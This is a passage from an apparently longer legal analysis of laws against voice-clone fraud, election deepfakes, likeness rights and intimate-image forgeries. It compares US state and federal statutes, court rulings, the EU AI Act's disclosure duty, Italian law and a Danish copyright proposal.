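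The argument for heavier sentences is similarly weak, because a fraudster who already faces 20 years for wire fraud, plus two for identity theft, is unlikely to be deterred by a few more. Federal sentencing guidelines also recommend extra punishment for people who target vulnerable victims. A higher maximum would matter more where ordinary fraud carries a short sentence.

The best argument concerns the companies and programmers who supply the tools. Someone who knowingly helps a fraudster can be guilty of aiding the fraud, but US prosecutors must prove that the supplier meant to help it succeed. That is hard to prove if a company only had good reason to suspect its customer of fraud. The UK's Fraud Act separately makes it an offence to make or supply an article, including software, knowing that it is designed for use in fraud or intending it to be used that way. Even this offence would rarely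 apply to a general voice-cloning service, which has many lawful uses.

A special offence of fraud by voice clone can also make a prosecutor's job harder, because the state must prove that the voice was artificial, and few victims record their calls. In a wire fraud case, prosecutors don't have to prove whether the voice came from software or a human mimic.

The larger gaps are in enforcement. Cryptocurrency investment scams cost Americans $7.2 billion in 2025, more than any other kind of fraud in the FBI's report. The FBI attributes them largely to organised groups in Southeast Asia that use trafficked people as forced labour. Wire fraud law already covers calls and messages from abroad, but the authorities still have to identify the people responsible and get them into an American court, and a state law on voice clones doesn't help them do either.

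### The FTC's impersonation rule

In 2024, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, adopted a civil rule against impersonating governments and businesses. It forbids posing as a government body, a company or one of their officers in a way that matters to consumers' decisions, or misrepresenting an affiliation with them. The rule applies with or without AI, so it covers both cloned voices and forged letterheads.

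The FTC acknowledged that such impersonation had always been illegal, but said a formal rule would let it seek refunds for consumers and civil penalties. This was a substantial change because the Supreme Court had held in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021) that the agency could not use its usual court procedure to recover money for victims.

The rule doesn't cover a caller who pretends only to be a grandson, because a grandson is neither a business nor an official. If an accomplice then comes on the line posing as a police officer, the rule covers that part of the call.

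When the FTC issued the rule, it also proposed banning the impersonation of individuals, citing harm to consumers and to the people impersonated. A second proposal would have made companies liable for supplying goods or services that they knew, or had reason to know, others would use for unlawful impersonation. The technology industry worried about the words "had reason to know", since a company could be liable without intending or noticing the fraud.

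The FTC listed the objections in a Federal Register notice (2024). The Consumer Technology Association asked whether companies would have to police the misuse of their products, and whether the proposal would discourage new products. The FTC had said its amendments would create no compliance costs, because supplying the means of deception was already unlawful. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz disputed this, although it supported the ban on impersonating individuals.

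In December 2024 the FTC decided not to proceed "at this time" with the proposal on suppliers, which would have added most to existing law. It held a hearing on the impersonation of individuals on 17 January 2025, three days before a new administration took office. That hearing is the latest event in the timeline in *FTC Impersonation Scams Rule Comments*, by the consumer group Truth in Advertising.

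### Three state laws

New Jersey enacted its deepfake law on 2 April 2025, Washington two weeks later, and Pennsylvania in July. All three laws cover pictures as well as voices. BakerHostetler's *Washington State Broadly Criminalizes All Malicious Deepfakes* (2025) calls Washington's law the first in the country to cover malicious deepfakes in general, not only sexual or political ones, although New Jersey's law is also general and came first.

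The Washington State Legislature's *Substitute House Bill 1205* (2025) defines a "forged digital likeness" as a picture or audio recording of an identifiable person that someone has digitally created or altered to be "indistinguishable" from a genuine one. The likeness must also misrepresent the person and be likely to deceive a reasonable viewer or listener. Pennsylvania borrowed the term for its offence of "digital forgery". In the federal TAKE IT DOWN Act, "digital forgery" instead means a synthetic intimate image.

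| | Washington | Pennsylvania | New Jersey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realism requirement | Indistinguishable from the genuine article and likely to deceive | Closely resembles the genuine article and is likely to deceive | Appears to a reasonable person to be a realistic depiction |
| Forbidden act | Distributing it as genuine | Making and distributing it as genuine | Making it is enough |
| Mental element | Intent to defraud, harass, threaten or intimidate, or another unlawful purpose | Intent to defraud or injure anyone, or to help someone else do so | Purpose of furthering any crime or offence, or knowledge that someone else will use it for one |
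| Satire and news | Broad exception for matters of public interest, including satire and parody | Exception for "constitutionally protected activity"; defence for those who give notice of the fake | Making it is no offence without a link to a crime or offence |
| Maximum prison term | 364 days | Five years, or seven if part of a scheme to defraud, coerce or steal | Five years |

Washington's word "indistinguishable" could help defendants. Listeners in the Barrington experiment recognised clones as artificial more often than not, so a defence lawyer could argue that a particular clone fooled a frightened grandparent but was not indistinguishable from the real voice. Pennsylvania's wording, "closely resemble", avoids this argument.

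The laws also protect satire differently. Washington's exception lists political, religious, newsworthy and several other kinds of public interest, which gives a satirist fairly clear guidance. The exception in the Pennsylvania General Assembly's *Act 35* (2025) gives much less, because people have to work out what the Constitution protects. This matters because the law covers an intent to "injure anyone" as well as an intent to defraud, and that might include a campaigner who makes a realistic fake to damage a politician's reputation. Labelling the fake is safest, because taking reasonable steps to warn the audience is a defence.

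According to the New Jersey Legislature, the state's main offence applies to a person who makes deceptive media to attempt or further "any crime or offense", with theft and fraud among the examples. This link to another offence gives the state a strong answer to a free-speech challenge, because speech that forms part of a crime has little protection, but it also makes the law depend heavily on other offences. According to WHYY's *Creating and sharing deceptive AI-generated media is now a crime*, one of the law's leading supporters was Francesca Mani, a high school student who had been the victim of a deepfake two years earlier and who said the person responsible received only a short suspension.

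All three laws are of limited use against the labelled sexual image in the second example case. The Washington and Pennsylvania laws apply only if the maker presents the fake as genuine. In New Jersey, the result depends on whether posting the image breaks another law.

### Whether the bail call fits the new offences

Pennsylvania officials had calls like this one in mind. Commonwealth of Pennsylvania's *Governor Shapiro Signs New Digital Forgery Law* quotes the state's secretary of aging saying financial exploitation had become the most reported form of abuse of older residents. Insurance Journal's *Pennsylvania Digital Forgery Law Targets AI Scams and Financial Exploitation* (2025) gives a grandchild's faked voice as an example of what the law covers.

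The Washington and Pennsylvania laws may not cover live voice cloning, because both refer to an "audio recording" of a person's voice. If the fraudster plays a clip he has prepared, the law plainly applies to the clip. If software speaks his words in the grandson's voice during a live conversation, he can argue that there was no recording. He might also argue that talking to one person isn't "distributing" anything. A court could well reject both arguments, given what legislators were trying to achieve, but a prosecutor can avoid them by charging theft or wire fraud.

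Pennsylvania's felony also adds less than it appears to. The state already treats theft of more than $2,000 as a felony of the same degree, and bail scammers usually ask for more than that. The new offence is most useful when the sum is small or the fraudster wants something other than money.

New Jersey's law can apply earlier. A person who clones the grandson's voice to commit fraud has broken it even if police arrest him before he dials. The law also covers someone who makes the clip for another person, knowing it will be used in a crime. That could help against people who produce fakes to order for criminal gangs.

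By contrast, Pennsylvania exempts any "provider or developer" of the technology used, even a developer who knows what its customers are doing. Washington protects online services and telephone companies from liability based solely on other people's content. These exemptions spare legitimate companies from monitoring every user, but they also leave out the suppliers, who were the strongest reason for having a separate law.

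The criminal laws do little for the grandson. Pennsylvania's definition requires that the likeness was made and distributed without his consent, so the law at least treats the voice as his. Washington went further in 2026 by adding forged digital likenesses to its civil law on personality rights, as Cooley's *Washington State Expands Personality Rights Law to Cover AI-Generated Deepfakes* (2026) explains. Since 11 June that year, a person can have a claim over unauthorised use of a forged likeness without proving fraud.

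### Federal bills and an Italian offence

In November 2025 Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Neal Dunn, a Florida Republican, introduced the *AI Fraud Deterrence Act* (2025) in the US House of Representatives. Its findings mention AI imitations of the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, and the secretary of state, Marco Rubio, in calls to other officials. The bill would raise penalties for mail fraud, wire fraud, bank fraud and money laundering committed "with the assistance of artificial intelligence", and extend the law against impersonating federal officials to cover the use of AI.

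Dunn said in a statement on the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's website that the bill "strengthens penalties", but the increases are in fines. For wire fraud committed with AI, the maximum fine would be $1 million, compared with a usual limit of $250,000 for an individual, or twice the gain or loss if that is more. The maximum prison term would stay at 20 years, and the terms for bank fraud, money laundering and impersonating officials would not change either. A larger fine will make little difference to most fraudsters who can't repay their victims.

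The bill's trigger is also too broad. A fraudster who used a chatbot to correct the spelling in his emails would arguably have committed fraud with the assistance of AI, even if the corrections made no difference to the victim. The provision on impersonating officials exempts satire and parody, but only if the content carries a clear disclosure that it is not authentic. Much satire would be weaker with such a notice, and the First Amendment may protect it without one.

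The House referred the bill to its Judiciary Committee. A 2024 version had lapsed when the previous Congress ended. In March 2026 Senators Tim Sheehy and Lisa Blunt Rochester introduced the *AI Fraud Accountability Act of 2026*, which went to the Senate Commerce Committee. Any bill this Congress has not passed when it ends in early January 2027 will also lapse.

Italy's Law 132 of 2025, in force since October that year, makes it a crime to cause a person unjust harm by sharing AI-falsified images, videos or voices of them without their consent, if the material is capable of deceiving people about whether it is genuine. The sentence is one to five years in prison. The offence protects the person imitated, so in the bail call a prosecutor would have to show that the fraudster harmed the grandson, not just the grandparent.

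The same Italian law has a general sentencing rule that suits the bail call better. A court can increase the sentence for an ordinary crime, such as fraud, if the use of AI was an insidious means of committing it, made it harder for the victim or the authorities to defend against, or worsened its consequences. Using a cloned voice to convince a grandparent would probably qualify, but using AI only to correct spelling would not.

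## Wider deepfake laws on elections, labelling and likeness

Most of the laws described so far apply only to deepfakes that are sexual or used for fraud or another wrong. Some legislators have tried to regulate realistic fakes much more widely. California and Minnesota restricted deepfakes of politicians around elections, the European Union requires disclosure of deepfakes on any subject, and Denmark's government wants to give everyone control over realistic imitations of their face and voice. Laws this broad also cover satire and political argument, and federal judges have ruled against several of the American laws.

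### What the election laws covered

On 26 July 2024 Christopher Kohls, who comments on politics as "Mr Reagan", posted a mock campaign advertisement on YouTube in which an AI clone of Vice President Kamala Harris's voice said things she had never said. Kohls labelled the video a parody and disclosed that sounds or images were edited or digitally generated, but Elon Musk shared it on X without mentioning either. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, responded that manipulating a voice in this way "should be illegal", according to *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge* (Spoto, 2025). Newsom signed two bills on election deepfakes that September.

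The first, AB 2839, applied to people who share deepfakes. It covered "materially deceptive" pictures and recordings, meaning digitally made or altered ones that would "falsely appear to a reasonable person to be an authentic record". The law banned knowingly sharing one near an election if it showed a candidate doing or saying something they had not and was reasonably likely to harm the candidate's reputation or chances of winning. It also covered fakes of election officials, ballots and voting machines that were likely to undermine confidence in the result. Anyone who received such material could sue anyone who posted or reposted it.

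AB 2655 required large online platforms to let Californians report election deepfakes, to remove some of the reported posts and to label others. MediaPost's *Musk, Rumble And Others Battle California AG Over Deep Fake Law* describes a similar test for the posts platforms had to block, which also depended on likely harm to a candidate's reputation or chances of winning.

Minnesota passed a criminal law on election deepfakes in May 2023. The Volokh Conspiracy's *No Preliminary Injunction in Challenge to Minnesota Election Deepfake Law* (2026) quotes the law's definition of a deepfake as a recording, image or other technological representation "so realistic that a reasonable person would believe it" shows real speech or conduct. Sharing one within 90 days before an election was a crime if the person depicted had not consented and the sharer intended to injure a candidate or influence the result.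 A 2024 amendment changed the periods covered and added the unusual penalty that state and local candidates who break the law forfeit their nomination or office.

Minnesota's law therefore depends on what the sharer intended, while AB 2839 depended mostly on the fake's likely effect. Neither law requires the fake to have deceived any voters.

### Why AB 2839 failed

Kohls sued California. The satirical website The Babylon Bee and another humorist, Kelly Chang Rickert, later joined him. In October 2024 Judge John Mendez temporarily blocked AB 2839, which he called "a blunt tool that hinders humorous expression", The Washington Times (2024) reported. His *Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment (AB 2839)* (US District Court for the Eastern District of California, 2025) made the block permanent for these three plaintiffs.

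Mendez found the law content-based because it singled out particular subjects, such as candidates and voting equipment. It also favored some viewpoints by banning fakes that damaged a candidate but not equally false ones that made her look better. Candidates could post fakes of themselves with a disclaimer, but other people had that option only if they were joking. The state agreed that strict scrutiny applied.

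California compared AB 2839 to defamation and fraud laws, which the First Amendment permits. Mendez rejected the comparison because AB 2839 required only that harm was likely, and it counted harm to a candidate's electoral prospects as well as to their reputation. Unlike fraud law, it did not require that anyone had relied on the lie or been injured by it. Under *Alvarez*, the Supreme Court's ruling on lies about military medals, an intention to deceive does not by itself remove First Amendment protection. Mendez also worried that letting almost any recipient sue would invite malicious lawsuits.

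Mendez did accept that the state had a compelling interest in protecting elections. California's expert said that political deepfakes can confuse people, keep them from voting and weaken their trust in the result. Mendez also cited the fake Biden calls in New Hampshire as an example of voters being deceived, although none of the three voters who sued over those calls had believed them.

The law failed because Mendez thought California had less restrictive options. Candidates could already sue for defamation, and the state could pay for fact-checking or public education. The state's expert replied that deepfakes are "sticky" and spread too quickly for a government to counter. The plaintiffs' expert pointed to two tools already on X: Community Notes, which lets users attach corrections to posts, and the chatbot Grok. Mendez ruled that California had not shown that such alternatives would not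 work.

This is the least convincing part of his ruling. A correction helps only if people who saw the fake see the correction before they vote, and a fake released the night before an election leaves almost no time for that. A defamation case can last for years, and a candidate who wins one does not get a new election. But the state had the burden of proof, and AB 2839 went beyond last-minute fakes. It applied from 120 days before an election, when opponents usually have plenty of time to reply.

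Mendez also found the law too vague. His example was a satirical video in which a candidate calls for open borders. It might please her supporters and anger everyone else, so nobody could predict whether it would harm her chances. When he asked the state's lawyer whether AB 2839 covered the Harris video, the lawyer took no position, even though that video had started the dispute.

### Compulsory labels and voluntary ones

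AB 2839 exempted satire and parody only if the creator added a notice that the media "has been manipulated for purposes of satire or parody". California argued that this was a modest disclosure rule, like those requiring campaigns to say who paid for an advertisement, and that courts should apply a less demanding test than strict scrutiny.

Mendez disagreed because the rule forced comedians to put the state's words into their creative work. He wrote that a mandatory disclaimer for parody "would kill the joke". The notice also had to be so large that it would often fill the whole screen.

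The state offered to drop the size requirement, but Mendez thought the rule would still fail because it would single out humour for labelling and ignore fakes meant to deceive. That objection makes more sense if the label rule is all that survives, because the rest of AB 2839 banned most of those deceptive fakes outright. His reasoning might allow a smaller notice on all deceptive fakes, though he said that even a pure disclosure rule faces strict scrutiny unless it concerns commercial speech.

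Minnesota's law does not require a label, but Kohls had chosen to label his video as parody. The Eighth Circuit appeals court held in February 2026 that a video labelled this way is not "so realistic" that a reasonable person would believe it. The law therefore did not apply to Kohls, and he could not challenge it. Mendez had found that California's AB 2839 covered the same Harris advertisement, because the cloned voice appeared authentic and the video lacked the notice in the form the state required.

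Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute (2026), which represents Kohls, objects that the word "parody" was in the video's title and not in the video itself. It argues that the test under Minnesota's law is only how realistic the video is, with no exception for accompanying text. The objection has merit, since the title disappears when someone copies the video. The Eighth Circuit's reading protects Kohls for now, but it does not bind Minnesota's own courts, which have the final say on what a state law means. It also does not protect people who repost his work without the title.

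### Rulings that left free speech undecided

Mary Franson, a Republican state legislator, had done that by sharing Musk's post of the video. The Eighth Circuit agreed that she could challenge Minnesota's law, because a reasonable person might have believed the unlabelled version. But it refused to block the law while her case continued, because she had waited 16 months to sue over a law she had voted for. The court did not say whether the law violates the First Amendment, because it did not need to decide that question.

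In defending its law, Minnesota's attorney general, Keith Ellison, had submitted declarations from two experts who said that free debate alone could not counteract deepfakes. One of them, Jeff Hancock, had used ChatGPT and failed to notice that some of the references it generated were fake. The trial judge excluded his declaration, according to Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Kohls v. Ellison* (2024). The exclusion matters because a state that has to pass strict scrutiny needs good evidence that milder measures don't work.

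X Corp., Musk's social media company, separately sued Minnesota in 2025. It brought constitutional claims and a claim under Section 230, the 1996 federal law that protects websites from most liability for what their users post. In July the judge postponed the constitutional claims until the Kohls appeal was over but let the Section 230 claim proceed, according to Internet Cases' *Court gives X opportunity to raise Section 230 claim in deepfake case* (2025).

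That December, Judge Laura Provinzino refused to rule in X's favour because the company had not shown that the law could harm it, Law360's *X Corp. v. Ellison* reports. People who post election deepfakes might face charges, however, according to FindLaw. X amended its complaint, and Ellison asked the judge to dismiss this version too, arguing that X faced no credible threat of prosecution, Law360's *Minn. AG Says X Lacks Standing To Challenge Deepfake Law* reports. After three years, no court has decided whether Minnesota's law is constitutional.

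Section 230 helped the platforms more in California. In August 2025 Mendez ruled that it overrides AB 2655, because the state cannot make a platform liable for failing to remove or label its users' posts. He did not decide whether AB 2655 also violates the First Amendment. California appealed to the Ninth Circuit in September. In Alliance Defending Freedom's *Answering Brief of Appellees Rumble Inc., Rumble Canada Inc., The Babylon Bee* (2026), filed in March, the platform Rumble and its allies asked the court to uphold the ruling and argued that the law also violates the First Amendment, which would be a second ground for upholding it. The Ninth Circuit does not appear to have ruled by late 2026. The appeal does not cover the ruling on AB 2839.

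Judges in two other states have ruled on the free-speech question. In January 2026 Judge Shanlyn Park struck down Hawaii's Act 191, which banned "materially deceptive media" that risked harming a candidate's reputation or prospects, or changing how people vote. The Washington Times (2026) reports that she found the law discriminated by both content and speaker, a finding much like Mendez's.

Montana's 2025 law was narrower, prohibiting only AI content meant to deceive voters, and only in the 60 days before an election. Dan Bartel, a former state senator, had sent mailers with AI images of three candidates holding pride flags and wearing pronoun buttons, according to KTVQ's *Montana law restricting AI-generated political content heard in federal court* (2026). The law's sponsor defended it as a disclosure rule. Just before a hearing in August 2026, the state's election regulator decided the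 mailers were satire and announced he would dismiss the complaints against Bartel's committee, Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute said. Judge Susan Watters still ruled in September that the law violates the First Amendment, as Hansen reports in *Federal judge says AI deepfake election law violates First Amendment*.

| Case | Law | Result | Legal basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Kohls v. Bonta*, 2025 | California AB 2839 | State may not enforce it against the plaintiffs | First Amendment and vagueness |
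| *Kohls v. Bonta*, 2025 | California AB 2655 | Blocked, and California has appealed | Section 230 |
| *Kohls v. Ellison*, 2026 | Minnesota | No preliminary injunction; case continues | Standing and delay |
| *X Corp. v. Ellison*, 2025 | Minnesota | No early judgment for X; case continues | Standing |
| *The Babylon Bee v. Lopez*, 2026 | Hawaii Act 191 | Struck down | First Amendment and due process |
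| *Accountability in State Government v. Knudsen*, 2026 | Montana | Judge ruled for the committee | First Amendment |

### What a narrower election law could cover

Under the rulings, a law against every realistic fake of a politician covers too much harmless speech. If legislators limit the law to fakes that hurt a candidate, judges may say that it discriminates against criticism.

Mendez suggested three ways to narrow AB 2839. California could punish only false speech that actually interferes with, coerces or intimidates voters. It could cover only checkable falsehoods about the time, date, place or manner of voting. Or it could let only candidates who have suffered harm sue.

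A rule against false claims about voting procedure is the most promising. It applies whichever party benefits, and election officials know the correct procedure, so nobody has to guess how a joke will affect a campaign. Mendez cited an article by the law professor Eugene Volokh, who thinks such a rule raises fewer problems than a ban on lies about candidates. Requiring proof that a fake interfered with voting would also make a law easier to defend, but prosecutors would have to find people who stayed at home because of it. Letting only candidates sue would prevent nuisance claims, but deciding what harms a candidate would be just as hard.

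A law against false information about how to vote would not need to mention AI, since a printed leaflet with the wrong election date does the same damage as a deepfake with the wrong date. It would not cover a realistic fake recording of a candidate admitting to taking bribes, which could do far more to change the result. The candidate could sue for defamation, but probably not before polling day.

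Sexual deepfakes raise fewer of these difficulties. The person depicted is a specific victim, the subject is usually private, and the injury does not depend on how anyone votes. A guest on MPR News (2026) similarly said that a law on AI-generated intimate images is "probably much easier to defend" than California's restrictions on political speech.

### Europe's general duty to disclose

The EU's AI Act requires disclosure of deepfakes whether or not they concern an election. It defines a "deep fake" as an AI-generated or AI-manipulated image, audio or video that resembles existing persons, objects, places, entities or events and would falsely appear authentic or truthful. This is wider than the usual meaning, since an AI-generated photograph of a fictitious explosion at a real airport counts even if nobody appears in it.

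Article 50 sets out the duty, which has applied since 2 August 2026. A person or organisation that uses an AI system (a "deployer") must clearly disclose that a deepfake is artificial, no later than when people first see or hear it. The companies that provide the systems must separately add machine-readable marks that help other software detect AI content. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission opens consultation on draft guidelines for AI transparency obligations* describes the European Commission's plans for a voluntary code of practice and guidelines on both duties. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

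The act is more lenient towards art and humour. The maker of a deepfake in an evidently artistic, creative, satirical or fictional work still has to disclose it, but in a way that does not spoil the audience's enjoyment. A film studio could probably put the notice in the credits. This avoids the screen-filling disclaimer that Mendez objected to, but it still compels satirists to label their work, and it favours obvious jokes over deadpan ones because the satire has to be evident. An American judge who followed Mendez would apply strict scrutiny, whereas a European court would ask whether such a small burden is proportionate to the aim of preventing deception, and it probably is.

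The disclosure duty has a large gap, because the act does not count someone as a deployer if they use AI for a personal, non-professional activity. A political consultant who makes a deepfake for a client has to disclose it, but someone who makes one at home for fun generally does not. Many of the fakes that embarrass politicians or humiliate colleagues are first made for fun at home.

Disclosure also addresses only deception. It does little for the victim of a labelled fake nude, and an illegal image stays illegal even if it is labelled as Article 50 requires. This helps to explain why the EU requires labels on deepfakes in general but, since December 2026, has banned AI tools only for making sexual ones.

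### Rights over a face and a voice

Likeness laws give the person depicted a right over the imitation. Tennessee passed the best-known American example, the Ensuring Likeness, Voice, and Image Security (ELVIS) Act, in 2024. It gives everyone a property right in their name, photograph, voice and likeness. It defines a voice to include a simulation, as long as listeners can readily identify the person. That wording does not mention AI, so it may also cover human mimics, even those who are not selling a product, unlike the mimic in Bette Midler's case.

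The NO FAKES bill, which members of both parties reintroduced in Congress in April 2025, would create a similar right throughout the United States. It covers only a "digital replica", meaning a newly created, computer-generated and highly realistic representation of an identifiable person's voice or appearance, so it excludes human mimics. Under its own terms, the bill would count as an intellectual property law under Section 230, which does not protect websites from such claims. It would therefore avoid the problem that defeated AB 2655.

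Denmark's culture minister, Zenia Stampe, introduced a bill on 8 October 2026 to ban sharing realistic digital imitations of people's appearance and voice without their consent. B.T.'s *Kulturminister vil forbyde at dele AI-kopier af personer* (2026) reports that Stampe told the news agency Ritzau someone had turned a photograph from her profile into a video in which she seemed to speak. She found it very intrusive, even if such a video is labelled as satire at the end. She hopes the law will take effect at the new year. The government has missed earlier dates of 31 March 2026, given in *Danish proposal on digitally generated imitations* (2025), an unofficial translation of a draft, and 1 July, given in a later version.

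The Danish draft protects "personal, physical characteristics" for 50 years after the person's death, according to Dennemeyer, an intellectual property firm. It covers everyone, including foreigners. The Danish column in the table follows the published draft.

| | ELVIS Act, Tennessee | NO FAKES bill, US Congress | Danish proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realism requirement | None, but the person must be identifiable | Highly realistic and computer-generated | Realistic and digitally generated |
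| Forbidden act | Unauthorised commercial use, or knowingly making an unauthorised voice or likeness public | Publishing an unauthorised replica | Making an imitation public without consent |
| Makers of tools | Liable if imitation without permission is the tool's main purpose | Liable if the tool is mainly for unauthorised replicas | Not covered by the new right |
| Satire | Exempt as far as the First Amendment protects it | Exempt, along with news, criticism and documentaries | Exempt, unless it is seriously dangerous misinformation |
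| After death | At least ten years | Up to 70 years | 50 years |

Such a right makes sharing unlawful by default, unlike the offences described earlier. Virginia's law on sexual deepfakes, for example, punishes only malicious sharing. Under the Danish proposal, sharing a realistic imitation, even a flattering or labelled one, is unlawful unless the person agreed or an exception applies.

This is close to Kirkpatrick's view that a deepfake wrongs people by taking away a decision that belongs to them. In the third example case, the man would break the proposed Danish rule by posting the realistic bikini picture, but not by keeping it to himself.

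Exceptions therefore matter much more than they do in a law based on harm. Broadcasters need one to show a fake while exposing it, film-makers need one to recreate a historical speech, and satirists need one most of all. The Danish draft exempts imitations that are mainly caricature, satire, parody, pastiche, or criticism of power or society. But they lose this protection if they are misinformation that could seriously endanger other people's rights or essential interests, according to IP Helpdesk (2026), an EU advice service. Euronews' *Denmark introduces bill to protect people’s faces and voices from deepfakes* (2026) reports that the October bill keeps this limit.

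The limit is understandable, since anyone caught making a malicious fake can call it satire. But it also makes a satirist's rights depend partly on how an audience might misunderstand the joke. According to Mondaq, some caricature could remain unlawful, depending on its content and context. Stampe admits that drawing the line will be difficult and wants the courts to do it. Until they do, platforms will have to decide which reported posts to remove, and they have little reason to keep users' satire up.

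### The objections to using copyright

Denmark's draft puts the new right in the country's Copyright Act, so a victim would not have to prove damage to her reputation and could use the procedures platforms already have for removing material that infringes copyright. A guest post in The IPKat's *Deepfakes* says the aim is to replace a patchwork of criminal law and personality rights with a predictable legal basis.

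Copyright law is nevertheless an awkward place for a right over one's likeness. Copyright rewards people for creating something, and people don't create their own faces. It also exists largely to let owners sell and license their work. That suits an actor negotiating with a studio better than an office worker who wants a picture taken down, and it could encourage employers to ask for rights over their staff's voices. The long protection after death is hard to reconcile with a right based on consent, because heirs could use it to block an unflattering film about a politician who died decades ago.

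Other countries face the same choice. A Dutch proposal would extend the related rights that protect performers, with protection lasting 70 years after death, according to slides by Teilmann-Lock (2025). Its definition covers only AI material that a person might mistake for authentic. *Copyright or personality rights* (Melian Pérez and Herrerías Castro, 2026) critically examines Denmark's choice. Personality rights protect a person's image, reputation and private life, and European courts have long weighed these interests against free expression.

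Denmark may also need a new right less than its government suggests. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) reports concern about adding one to existing rules, since the country's criminal code already prohibits identity theft and its marketing law bars businesses from using people's pictures without permission. However, these laws don't cover every deepfake. Stampe mentioned hundreds of fake posts about Greenland that misused the politician Karsten Hønge, and political fakes like those may not involve a sale or a sexual image.

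### The cartoon and the voting call

In the fourth example case, an artist publishes a cartoon nude of a head of government. AB 2839, Minnesota's law, the AI Act's disclosure duty and the Danish proposal all require some degree of realism, so none covers the cartoon. Tennessee's law does not require realism, so the artist would have to rely on its exception for satire.

A photorealistic version is much riskier. The artist would probably have to disclose that it was fake in the EU, though the lighter rule for satire might apply. In Denmark a judge would have to decide whether the picture was mainly satire and whether it was dangerous misinformation. Minnesota could prosecute if the artist shared it during the election period to hurt the politician's chances, unless a label made clear that it was fake. Laws on sexual deepfakes might also apply. The *Falwell* ruling protects a cruel parody that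 nobody could take as fact, but it offers much less protection for a picture that looks like a photograph.

The sixth case is an automated call in a candidate's cloned voice that tells people not to vote. Minnesota's law fits it well if the call goes out during the election period, because the voice is realistic, the candidate has not consented, and the caller wants to influence the result. AB 2839 would probably have covered it too, but anyone California pursued could now repeat the arguments that won in *Kohls v. Bonta*. If the message says that voting now will cost people their vote in November, it also misstates how elections work, so even the narrow kind of law that Mendez suggested could punish it.

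The AI Act would require the caller to say that the voice is artificial. Someone trying to trick voters will not do that, but regulators could fine the consultant for the omission if they could identify them. Likeness laws, unlike the TCPA, would help the candidate, who could sue in Tennessee over the unauthorised use of their voice, and perhaps in Denmark if a mass call counts as making the imitation public.

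## The TAKE IT DOWN Act and 48-hour removal

The TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025 makes it a federal crime to publish intimate images of someone, real or fake, without their consent. It also requires websites and apps to remove these images within 48 hours of a valid request. Because the Act covers only intimate images, it avoids much of the conflict with satire that election and likeness laws create.

Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, introduced the bill after reports that high school students were turning ordinary pictures of classmates into nudes, according to Beck, in *The Rabbit Hole*. One victim, Elliston Berry, was 14 when a classmate did this to her. Senator Cory Booker, a New Jersey Democrat, delayed the bill because he thought its wording was vague and its penalties too broad, but he dropped his opposition after negotiating some changes. The Senate passed it by unanimous consent in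 February 2025, and the House passed it by 409 votes to 2 in April. *A Takedown of the Take It Down Act*, on Eric Goldman's blog, argues that the House ignored objections from civil liberties groups and skipped real debate over amendments. President Trump signed the bill on 19 May 2025. The criminal provisions took effect immediately, while platforms had a year to prepare for the removal duty.

### The crime of publishing a digital forgery

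The U.S. *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) defines a "digital forgery" as an intimate picture of an identifiable person "created through the use of software, machine learning, artificial intelligence" or other technology, including by altering a real picture. The picture must be "indistinguishable from an authentic visual depiction of the individual" when a reasonable person views it as a whole. The Act takes its definition of "intimate" from a 2022 federal law on civil claims, which covers exposed genitals, exposed female nipples and sexually explicit conduct, among other things. A person is identifiable if the picture shows their face, their likeness or another distinguishing feature, such as a birthmark.

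To convict someone of publishing a forgery of an adult, prosecutors must prove five things:

1. The accused knowingly published it through an online service.
2. The person depicted did not consent to its publication.
3. That person had not voluntarily exposed "what is depicted" in a public or commercial setting.
4. What is depicted is not a matter of public concern.
5. The accused intended to cause harm, or the publication did cause the person harm, which can be psychological, financial or reputational.

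The last element makes the offence broader than the early state laws that require malice. A man who posts a fake nude of a colleague as a joke can be guilty if it distresses her.

Congress copied the third element from the offence on real images, and it is hard to apply to fakes. A fake shows something that never happened, so the person depicted cannot have exposed it. But if she has sold nude pictures of herself, a defendant could argue that she had already exposed her body commercially. The same element probably defeats a prosecution on behalf of the performer whose body appears in a face-swapped film, because even if a tattoo identifies her, she chose to appear naked in a commercial film.

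The text also leaves open whether the accused must have known that the person did not consent, since "knowingly" comes before "publish" and the other elements of the offense follow in a separate list. American judges often presume that a criminal law requires knowledge of the facts that make the conduct wrong, so they may well require it here.

For forgeries of minors, prosecutors don't have to prove anything about consent, earlier exposure or public concern. They must prove that the accused intended to "abuse, humiliate, harass, or degrade the minor" or to arouse or gratify anyone's sexual desire. This protects children less than adults in one respect, because unintended harm is not enough for a conviction, as it can be when the victim is an adult. The offence excludes images that count as child pornography or obscene depictions of child sexual abuse under older federal laws, which carry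 much heavier sentences. It therefore mainly covers fake nudes that are not sexual enough for those laws.

Threatening to publish an intimate image is a separate offence if the purpose is intimidation, coercion, extortion or causing mental distress. The maximum prison terms are:

| | Adult depicted | Minor depicted |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing a real image or a forgery | 2 years | 3 years |
| Threatening to publish a real image | 2 years | 3 years |
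| Threatening to publish a forgery | 18 months | 30 months |

A threat involving a fake carries a shorter sentence than one involving a real image, and it is hard to see why, since publishing either carries the same sentence. A person who publishes an image unlawfully must also pay the victim restitution and forfeit any proceeds and the equipment used. The act exempts good-faith reports to the police, use in legal proceedings, legitimate medical, scientific or educational purposes, and disclosures meant to help the person depicted.

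### Private messages and visible labels

The act does not define "publish", so a man who emails a fake nude of his colleague to one friend may not have published it. The Congressional Research Service notes that the dictionary meaning is to make something generally known, which would exclude a message to one person. But a federal court treated Twitter's direct messages as publishing in a case about another part of the Communications Act, which also contains this offence. If a judge finds the word ambiguous, a rule for interpreting criminal laws favours the defendant. A message to the whole office would be much easier to call publishing. Pinning a printed copy to the office noticeboard falls outside the offence, because the accused must use an online service.

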